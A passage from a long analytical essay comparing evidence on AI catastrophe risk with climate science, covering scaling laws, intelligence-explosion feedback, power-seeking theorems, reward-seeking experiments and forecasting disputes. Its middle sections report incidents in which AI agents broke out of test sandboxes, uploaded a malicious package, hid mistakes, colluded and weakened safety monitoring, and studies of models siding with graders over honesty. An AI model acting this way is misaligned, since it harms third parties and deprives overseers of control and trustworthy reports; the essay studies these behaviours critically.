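Such formulas have passed some demanding tests. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Outsiders can also check how the constants were fitted. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published chart and found that his constants did not fit it well. With their own constants, the formula gives almost the same error for Chinchilla, 1.98, but E is 1.82 instead of 1.69. The formula evidently predicts the total error better than it identifies the parts of that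 error.

The constants also change with the training text, the way software splits it into tokens, and the model's design. Developers have to refit them whenever one of these changes, whereas nobody needs to remeasure carbon dioxide's absorption for each new climate.

By 2025 developers were also spending heavily on reinforcement learning, which the formula does not cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve as computation increased. They fitted a curve to the early part of a very large run, and it predicted the later part well. This extends the older work, though each curve applies to only one kind of score under one training recipe.

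Researchers still can't tell what a model can do from its predicted error. The error is an average over all kinds of text, most of it mundane, and a small improvement can make a large difference on a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in about 0.5% of attempts, but with 99% accuracy per step it finishes in about 61% of attempts. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases.

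The link between prediction error and behaviour is weaker still. Two copies of a model with identical prediction error may behave differently after different later training, so that one refuses to help with a cyberattack and the other carries it out. The harm then depends on who is using the model and how well the target is defended. Scaling laws do better in independent tests than any other AI theory, but they have almost no link to catastrophe. In climate terms, they are more like a reliable formula for how much fuel a power station burns.

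### When AI speeds up AI research

Another body of theory concerns a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do better research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this loop could make progress accelerate even if the supply of computer chips stopped growing.

The answer depends mostly on one parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simplest version of the model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software efficiency lets developers run twice as many AI researchers. But good ideas also get harder to find, which lowers r. The table shows how the two effects balance.

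| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the fifth doubling, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 32 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 12 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 25 days |

Below 1 progress slows down, and above 1 it accelerates until something else limits it.

The mathematics is close to that of the warming equation, T₀ / (1 − f). Suppose the stock of chips grows at a steady rate, which pushes research along from outside the loop. For r below 1, the long-run growth of software is then:

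growth with the feedback = growth without it / (1 − r)

So r affects growth in the same way that the feedback fraction f affects warming. An r of 0.4 multiplies growth by 1.7, and an r of 0.8 multiplies it by 5. When r is 1, the formula has no finite answer, like the warming equation when f is 1.

The difference is in how well the two parameters are known. Knutti and Hegerl's typical value of f was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so nearly all of the plausible values were below 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If r is distributed evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that it is above 1. It is therefore uncertain whether there would be any acceleration at all, whereas the uncertainty about f concerns only the amount of warming.

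The full model has other uncertain inputs, including how much AI initially speeds up research, how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

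These numbers have little independent support. Eth and Davidson's paper and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues derived from the history of software and published in 2024. The two papers' agreement about r is therefore closer to one line of evidence than two. It is also unclear whether a value of r estimated from past research by people will hold when AI does the research.

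The main dispute is over the fixed stock of chips. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and a million new researchers with no new chips might spend most of their time waiting. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for chips. Substitution was easy in one version of their analysis but almost impossible in another, which accounted for the growing size of the most important experiments. Both versions are defensible, so we don't yet know whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

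But people could measure r, unlike much else in this subject. A company would record its total research effort and the computation it needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If the effort doubles and the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.3, r is 1.2. Staff, chips and AI assistance have all grown together, so it is hard to tell which produced the gain. A company could separate their effects by giving similar teams the same chips and different amounts of AI assistance.

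Published figures don't yet show how much harder the next improvement in AI will be to find. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It also reports that Claude's best speed-up of the code for training a small model rose from 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. AI is clearly doing more of the work, and doing some of it very well. But the share of research that AI leads is an input to the loop in which AI helps improve AI, and one coding task is a small piece of the output.

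Even a precise value of r would describe only how fast capabilities grow. That speed matters because faster growth would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting systems would turn against people.

### Do most goals favour gaining power?

A different tradition starts from an AI system's goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to keep running and gather resources, an idea Nick Bostrom later developed. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess can both do better with more computers, and neither can succeed after someone switches it off.

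Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example shows the idea. An agent can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it can bring about any one of three other outcomes. Assign a value to each of the four outcomes at random. The most valuable one is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the agent does best by staying on is:

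3 / 4 = 75%

With 99 other outcomes, it would be 99%. The theorems extend this to environments with many steps. If one choice keeps open a larger set of similar options than another, the agent does best to keep the larger set open under most ways of assigning the rewards.

The theorems are correct, so any dispute is about whether their assumptions describe real systems. They assume an agent that always acts optimally in an environment it fully knows. A 2022 follow-up relaxed the optimality assumption but kept the more important one, that changing the system's goal, without favouring any outcome over another, would change its behaviour to match.

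Critics most often attack the assumption that a system's goals are picked at random. Developers choose what to train for, and if they successfully train a system to shut down when asked, the number of alternatives to shutting down makes no difference. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They pointed out that similar counting would predict that neural networks can't learn anything general, because far more networks memorise their training data than find the pattern in it. Networks learn general patterns anyway, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Turner has since warned against using his theorems to predict how trained networks will behave.

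In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted the assumption of random goals but reached a weaker result. He concluded that agents with random desires would lean towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but he found no general lean towards acquiring resources or improving themselves. The theorems also use "power" to mean having options, and an agent can keep its own options open without taking away anyone else's.

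Defenders can reply that the argument never needed goals to be literally random. Training checks behaviour only in the situations that developers think to include, and many goals that fit those checks might still favour power in other situations. That seems right, but the question then becomes which goals training tends to produce, and the theorems don't address that.

Some rival accounts narrow the range of goals an AI might have. In its persona selection model, Anthropic treats a language model as something like an author that learns in its early training to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people, and treats the AI assistant as one of them. If that is right, the relevant goals are the ones such characters have, which are very different from the set of all possible goals. They aren't automatically safe, since many fictional characters want power.

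Of the theories here, the power-seeking argument is the most directly linked to catastrophe. It applies to every system that meets its assumptions, but nobody has shown that trained models meet them. It also gives no rate that an experiment could contradict, so it resembles an argument that some feedback amplifies warming, without estimating by how much.

### How training spreads behaviour nobody asked for

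The newest work tries to fill that gap by measuring how reinforcement learning changes behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that an equation from evolutionary biology does the bookkeeping. George Price published it in 1970 to work out how far natural selection shifts a population's average for some trait, such as tail length, between parents and offspring. For a trait that anyone can recognise from a model's written answers, it becomes:

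change in the trait's average level = covariance of (reweighting, trait)

The reweighting of an answer is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait gain probability on average.

Take 100 equally probable answers, of which 50 are correct and 50 are wrong. Flattery appears in 15 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones, so its level is 20%. The grader rewards only correctness, and one training step makes each correct answer 20% more probable and each wrong one 20% less. The new level of flattery is:

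(15 × 1.2 + 5 × 0.8) / 100 = 22%

Nobody rewarded flattery. It spread because it happened to accompany correct answers. (For traits measured inside the model, such as the activity of some internal feature, the full equation has a second term, because the same answer may register differently after the model changes.)

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the grader rewarded correct answers whether or not they matched the hint. When at least half the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. When only 10% or 25% were right, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. The equation's running total came within about three percentage points of the measured change. In a second experiment, on word problems, they used the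 equation to track 15 internal features of another small model, and the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

Those matches are less impressive than they look because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. The researchers need the probabilities from after the training step to calculate the covariance, so they are explaining a change that has already happened. A close match shows that their sampling works. Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

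Earth's energy balance is bookkeeping too. Physicists used it to predict warming because they could calculate the forcing in advance and because λ stays roughly constant as the planet warms. To make predictions, the equation for traits similarly needs a rule for calculating the reweighting before training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) goes further in that direction by introducing Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups and models. They say they hope such measurements will give people common ground for testing arguments that are so far mostly qualitative. Climate scientists got much the same common ground from λ.

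The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in one place. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and provides it, whatever its users or developers intended. People worry about this because a capable reward-seeker might deceive its overseers or tamper with the grading.

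A made-up example shows why variety could matter. Reward-seeking starts out a million times rarer than ordinary tricks, and each success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.02. In 1,000 rounds of one task, a trick and reward-seeking both succeed 1,000 times, and reward-seeking stays a million times rarer. Now divide the 1,000 rounds among ten tasks, each with its own trick. Each trick succeeds only 100 times, while reward-seeking still succeeds 1,000 times:

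1.02^900 / 1,000,000 = 55

Reward-seeking is now 55 times as common as any one trick. *Physics of RL*, an online post with a more careful toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. The example assumes that a success on one task strengthens reward-seeking on all the others. Most of the result depends on this assumption, which would have to be tested in real models.

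The evidence so far is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to show the effect. But a law that held across systems would have to explain why the two models differ.

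Models might behave differently after reinforcement learning because they started from different places. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how this stage of training can further strengthen tendencies that are already strong, so that a model's earlier tendencies have a lasting influence. Forecasts would then need a good measurement of each model's starting point as well as an equation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Its premise is that researchers lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training determines what it will do somewhere new.

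There are hints that forecasting is possible. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven training methods, the most important part of the change in a model's parameters grew in a nearly straight line. By extending that line from early in training, the researchers achieved more than 96% of the reasoning performance of a full run without finishing it. Nobody has yet shown that the same method can forecast a harmful trait. A convincing test would be for one group to publish its forecast of such a trait before another group trains the model.

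The link to catastrophe is harder to establish because selection can act only on behaviour that occurs, and researchers can estimate that selection only from behaviour in their samples. Soubki and colleagues could measure how often a model followed a wrong hint because it did so hundreds of times. No training run gives a model a real chance to seize power, so researchers would have no cases to count. They would have to measure a milder trait, such as lying to a grader, and separately establish how often it accompanies a tendency to seize power.

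## Does AI risk have a counterpart to the observational record?

AI companies have recorded many cases of milder misbehaviour, and in 2026 they began publishing them individually. Knowing why thermometer readings were so useful to climate scientists helps in judging how strong a conclusion these cases can support.

The readings all describe one continuing system, since the Earth of 1880 and the Earth of today obey the same physics. Scientists can calibrate the instruments against each other, and they know roughly where the thermometers were, so they can correct for the gaps. The response they want to understand has also begun, with about 1.1°C of warming so far.

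AI risk has a partial counterpart to the observational record. AI systems are becoming more capable every few months, and some have broken into computers that their operators never meant them to touch. But developers keep replacing these systems, so there is no single continuing system to observe, as there is with the climate. Calibration and coverage are decent for some AI records and very poor for others.

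### Capabilities on one scale

The closest thing AI has to a thermometer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI compiles from nearly 40 tests. A model needs results from at least four of them to get a score. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, somewhat as the Celsius scale was set by the freezing and boiling points of water.

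In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The first of these models, o1-mini, scored 137. At that pace, the best score 2.16 years later, in November 2026, would have been:

137 + 14 × 2.16 = 167

Epoch AI's newsletter that month reported that the actual record was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By this rough estimate, progress was half a year ahead of the line.

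Each model's 90% interval is a few points wide, so the index is often too imprecise to show which of two models with similar scores is better, but a rise of 37 points in two years is far too large to be noise.

The index is therefore good evidence about the pace of progress, but an unreliable basis for extrapolation. Models without the reasoning technique have improved by only 6 points a year, so anyone who had extended their trend would have missed more than half of the growth. Another invention or a shortage of chips could change the slope again. The index also measures only capability, not behaviour.

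Coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI gives priority to the most capable models, so its data on smaller ones are patchy. Outsiders also see little of what companies have not released. METR examined AI research inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR conceded that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

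### A trial that went out of date

METR has also tried to measure what AI does for people at work, which is harder than scoring tests. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's first trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI tools from February to June 2025, the tasks took 19% longer.

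METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the results of both.

| Trial | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR does not trust the later figures. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

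A made-up example shows how much held-back tasks can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five, reducing the total from 100 hours to 55, or by 45%. If the programmer submits only the five tasks on which AI saves one hour each, the saving measured in the trial is 10%.

METR therefore thinks its later estimates probably understate the speed-up, but it can't tell by how much. It could, for example, give everyone the same fixed tasks, or assign each programmer to do all their tasks either with or without AI. The second option would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks but would make it harder to recruit the keenest users of AI.

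The first trial was careful, and nothing since has shown that it was wrong about the tools it tested, but within months it was no longer informative about current tools. A temperature reading from 1880 still helps to constrain ECS because it is a measurement of the same planet. The second trial had a different problem, because the tools whose effect METR wanted to measure had changed the people taking part.

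### Incidents without a denominator

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own files and found break-ins by its Claude models. Both companies have since published more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, searched for other people's leaked API keys (codes that let a program use an online service) and left themselves instructions for covering up cheating. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to an October Fortune report.

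In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents from hacking exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

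How often do such things happen? Anthropic's figures allow at least three answers.

| What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|
| Three incidents in the first search, of 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Four incidents in the wider search, of 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Severely harmful action by Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of its incident | about 80% |

The first two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mostly because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely. The third applies to a situation researchers built to resemble one where the model had already misbehaved. A forecaster would want to know how often a model misbehaves when it has the means and something to gain, but nobody has counted those opportunities.

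The first search also missed one of the four incidents, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found that incident only while gathering files for METR, which is to investigate all four independently.

Companies' choices about what to publish further distort the record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's reports on new models probably describe more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often.

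OpenAI left out a case in which its agents made over 15,000 edits to a German programming forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the case resembled ones it had already shared. Outside researchers found the case and then traced similar activity to more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). If a company publishes one example of each kind of misbehaviour, readers can learn which kinds occur, but they can't calculate how often.

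OpenAI has since adopted rules under which any employee can flag a case. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. The rules are voluntary, and there is still no shared standard for what a company must report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. The public descriptions of many of METR's cases have too little detail to interpret with confidence.

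These gaps don't necessarily all hide danger. Some misbehaviour surely goes unnoticed, which is why the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. But Anthropic's four cases came from tests in which the task was to attack something, run without the safeguards on its released models. They may be weak evidence of how Claude behaves on ordinary tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

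### Misalignment or a door left open?

People who agree on what happened in an incident can still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, similarly saw them as a containment problem. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributed them to misconfigured test environments.

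By September Anthropic had changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned. It also thought it had been wrong to infer what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through each incident, slightly changing the evidence the models saw.

Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the target was real, even though it acknowledged more often that people might be harmed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

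Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped in the original incident as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. It kept going in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

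OpenAI has been less sure about some of its own cases. ABC News reported that in October the company described two in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. The company said this could be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Clearer instructions should help if an agent is merely over-persistent and has misjudged how far its task extends, but they may do much less if it discounts evidence that it is doing harm. Containment is partly a separate matter. Anthropic accepts that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, but that explains how the models got out, not why they behaved as they did afterwards.

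Reruns like these are the best way to narrow such disputes, but few outsiders can do them. Much of the other evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming less informative.

### Experiments on the parts

Much as climate scientists studied clouds and water vapour separately, AI researchers can take one tendency, change one thing and measure the result.

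Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran the experiment on OpenAI's o3 that found later versions sided more with their grader. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that seeks a high score and a model that tries to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping. To separate these motives, the researchers trained two copies of the same version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

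Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promises when it had learned that the grader liked honesty, and mostly broke them when it had learned the opposite. Someone who saw only the 9% would have thought it trustworthy.

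The method had to set the grader's preference against a second party's, because when Højmark and colleagues varied only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

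Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models because companies are doing more reinforcement learning and more capable models have more information about how people train and test them. Ordinary training may not remove the tendency, since a skilled reward-seeker scores as well as a model that does what its developers intend. This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, on programming tasks, without the safety training that a released model would get. The promise-breaking test compares only two points in that run, although tests of harmless coding habits, which covered more points, also showed a rise.

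The second experiment is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's blackmail test and two similar fictional dilemmas, in which an AI agent could sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average. The researchers gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour |
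|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because the model only gave advice in that training and never faced a temptation itself, yet it improved as much as it had with 28 times more text that closely resembled the test. It also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

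If good behaviour carries over this well from one setting to another, developers may not need to anticipate every situation in which a more capable system could go wrong. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't claim that this training would stop a model from learning to cheat its grader, so their results largely leave open the problem that Højmark and colleagues studied.

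Later events give some reason for the same caution. Anthropic has used these methods on every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the dilemmas. The later Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

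### From break-ins to catastrophe

One reason to think this record bears on catastrophe is that it has settled much of an older argument. Planned Obsolescence, a publication about AI, recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Companies now do all three. The agents have also done several of the things that worried people in advance, though nobody set out to train them to do so. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI's investigation found that some of its agents had worked together and that some models had tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records.

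On this view, the harm has been small because the systems are still limited, much as the warming by 1979 was small because carbon dioxide had risen by only about 20%. The same recklessness in a far more capable system could do far more damage. Given the experiment on o3, good behaviour in tests may also be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so the reassuring part of the record deserves less weight than the alarming part.

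The opposing argument starts with what the agents were trying to do. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models pursued only the exercise they had been given, and they did not work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Many security experts took a similar view of the wider set of incidents and thought basic controls could often have prevented them. In OpenAI's cases, models did conceal their actions and cooperate with other agents, but mostly to pass a test or finish a routine task.

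A catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes would require AI systems to gain power over people and keep it while people fought back. No incident comes close to that, and even a thousand computer break-ins would not show how often one leads to it. Scientists can reason from 1°C of warming to 3°C because both are amounts of the same thing, but an incident such as a stolen password differs in kind from human extinction.

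The sceptic is right about that last step, which no amount of data on break-ins can establish. But the record counts against confidence that developers can already get the behaviour they want, or that they would discover a failure before release. In Carlsmith's terms, it is evidence about the behaviour stage, and much weaker evidence about whether society would contain the damage.

It also doesn't establish whether models' behaviour is getting better or worse. In the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, down from 80%. But each time they took such action, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were correct.

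## Do past cases and expert forecasts put independent limits on the risk?

The last ice age gives climate scientists their strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C, and that evidence doesn't depend on modern thermometer readings. A comparable check on AI risk would have to be independent of both the theories and the record of how AI systems behave. People usually look for one in past events that resemble an AI catastrophe, or in the judgement of skilled forecasters.

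Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither past cases nor expert forecasts give estimates reliable enough to guide policy. They object to governments restricting what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing open models, because of an estimate that nobody can justify to those burdened by the restriction. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

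### Three ways to defend a probability

To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can count similar past events, calculate from a trusted theory, or ask the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers predict a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, and a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20% or so. The right set of past cases is harder to choose in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, so someone forecasting a Greek exit could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these reference classes whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

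Scientists can sometimes use theory to estimate a risk when they have no past cases to count, and the best example among threats to humanity is an asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that rocks 10 metres across arrive once a decade and rocks 100 metres across once every thousand years. If the trend continues, rocks a kilometre across arrive about once every 100,000 years. Scientists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

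This works because the same physical laws apply to large and small rocks. Ancient climates provide evidence about ECS for much the same reason. With AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model them.

The remaining source of estimates is expert judgement. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, applied Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to his figure and called it "a hunch with a percent sign". Such figures also change meaning as people repeat them. Shendruk's article changes the researcher's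 deadline from within a decade to 2030. It also lists Dario Amodei's 10–25% as a probability of extinction, although Amodei had spoken more vaguely of something going catastrophically wrong.

### Can a track record settle it?

We trust some people's hunches because they have often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, we could not tell from their track records which forecaster to believe.

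Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

The numbers are this large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, everything they agree on cancels out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. A forecaster who greatly overestimates rare events is easier still to catch. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about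 three of them to happen. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is:

0.99^300 = 5%

So people can detect this kind of error in principle. But nobody has a set of 300 resolved forecasts about events similar to an AI takeover, and a good record on elections or earthquakes might not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, but more because there is no reference class than because of the arithmetic.

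They also give reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which later forecasts can't offset, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to round up.

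Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That is a defensible view about policy, but it isn't evidence for a low probability over a high one. They also forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they say that 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which implies an optimistic estimate of about 0.015%.

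### What forecasters reply

Defenders of forecasting answer that everyone who argues about AI is already making predictions, and that numbers at least make the predictions clear. People disagree widely about what "negligible" or "unlikely" means. Numbers also help to expose contradictions. Suppose someone puts an AI catastrophe at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that would shut down the power grid, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These answers can't all be right, because the cyberattack route alone contributes:

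1% × 0.1% = 1 in 100,000

That is ten times their overall estimate. Nobody would have noticed if they had just called the risk negligible.

Forecasters also point out that they have done well without an obvious reference class. In December 2021, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, estimated a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

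The example supports forecasting in general better than it supports forecasts of extinction. Countries had invaded their neighbours many times before, troops were visibly gathering, and everyone learned the answer within weeks. For an AI catastrophe, the defenders argue more indirectly that people who repeatedly misjudge the pace of AI should lose credibility about where it leads. This is a reasonable proposal, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, has since tested it.

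### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes for superhuman AI. He collected dozens of past frequencies that might be relevant and used them to estimate the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes.

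The table gives his estimates over 50 years for each class. The ordinary average adds the numbers and divides by how many there are. The geometric average multiplies the odds together and takes a root, which gives very small values much more influence.

| Reference class | What he counted | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
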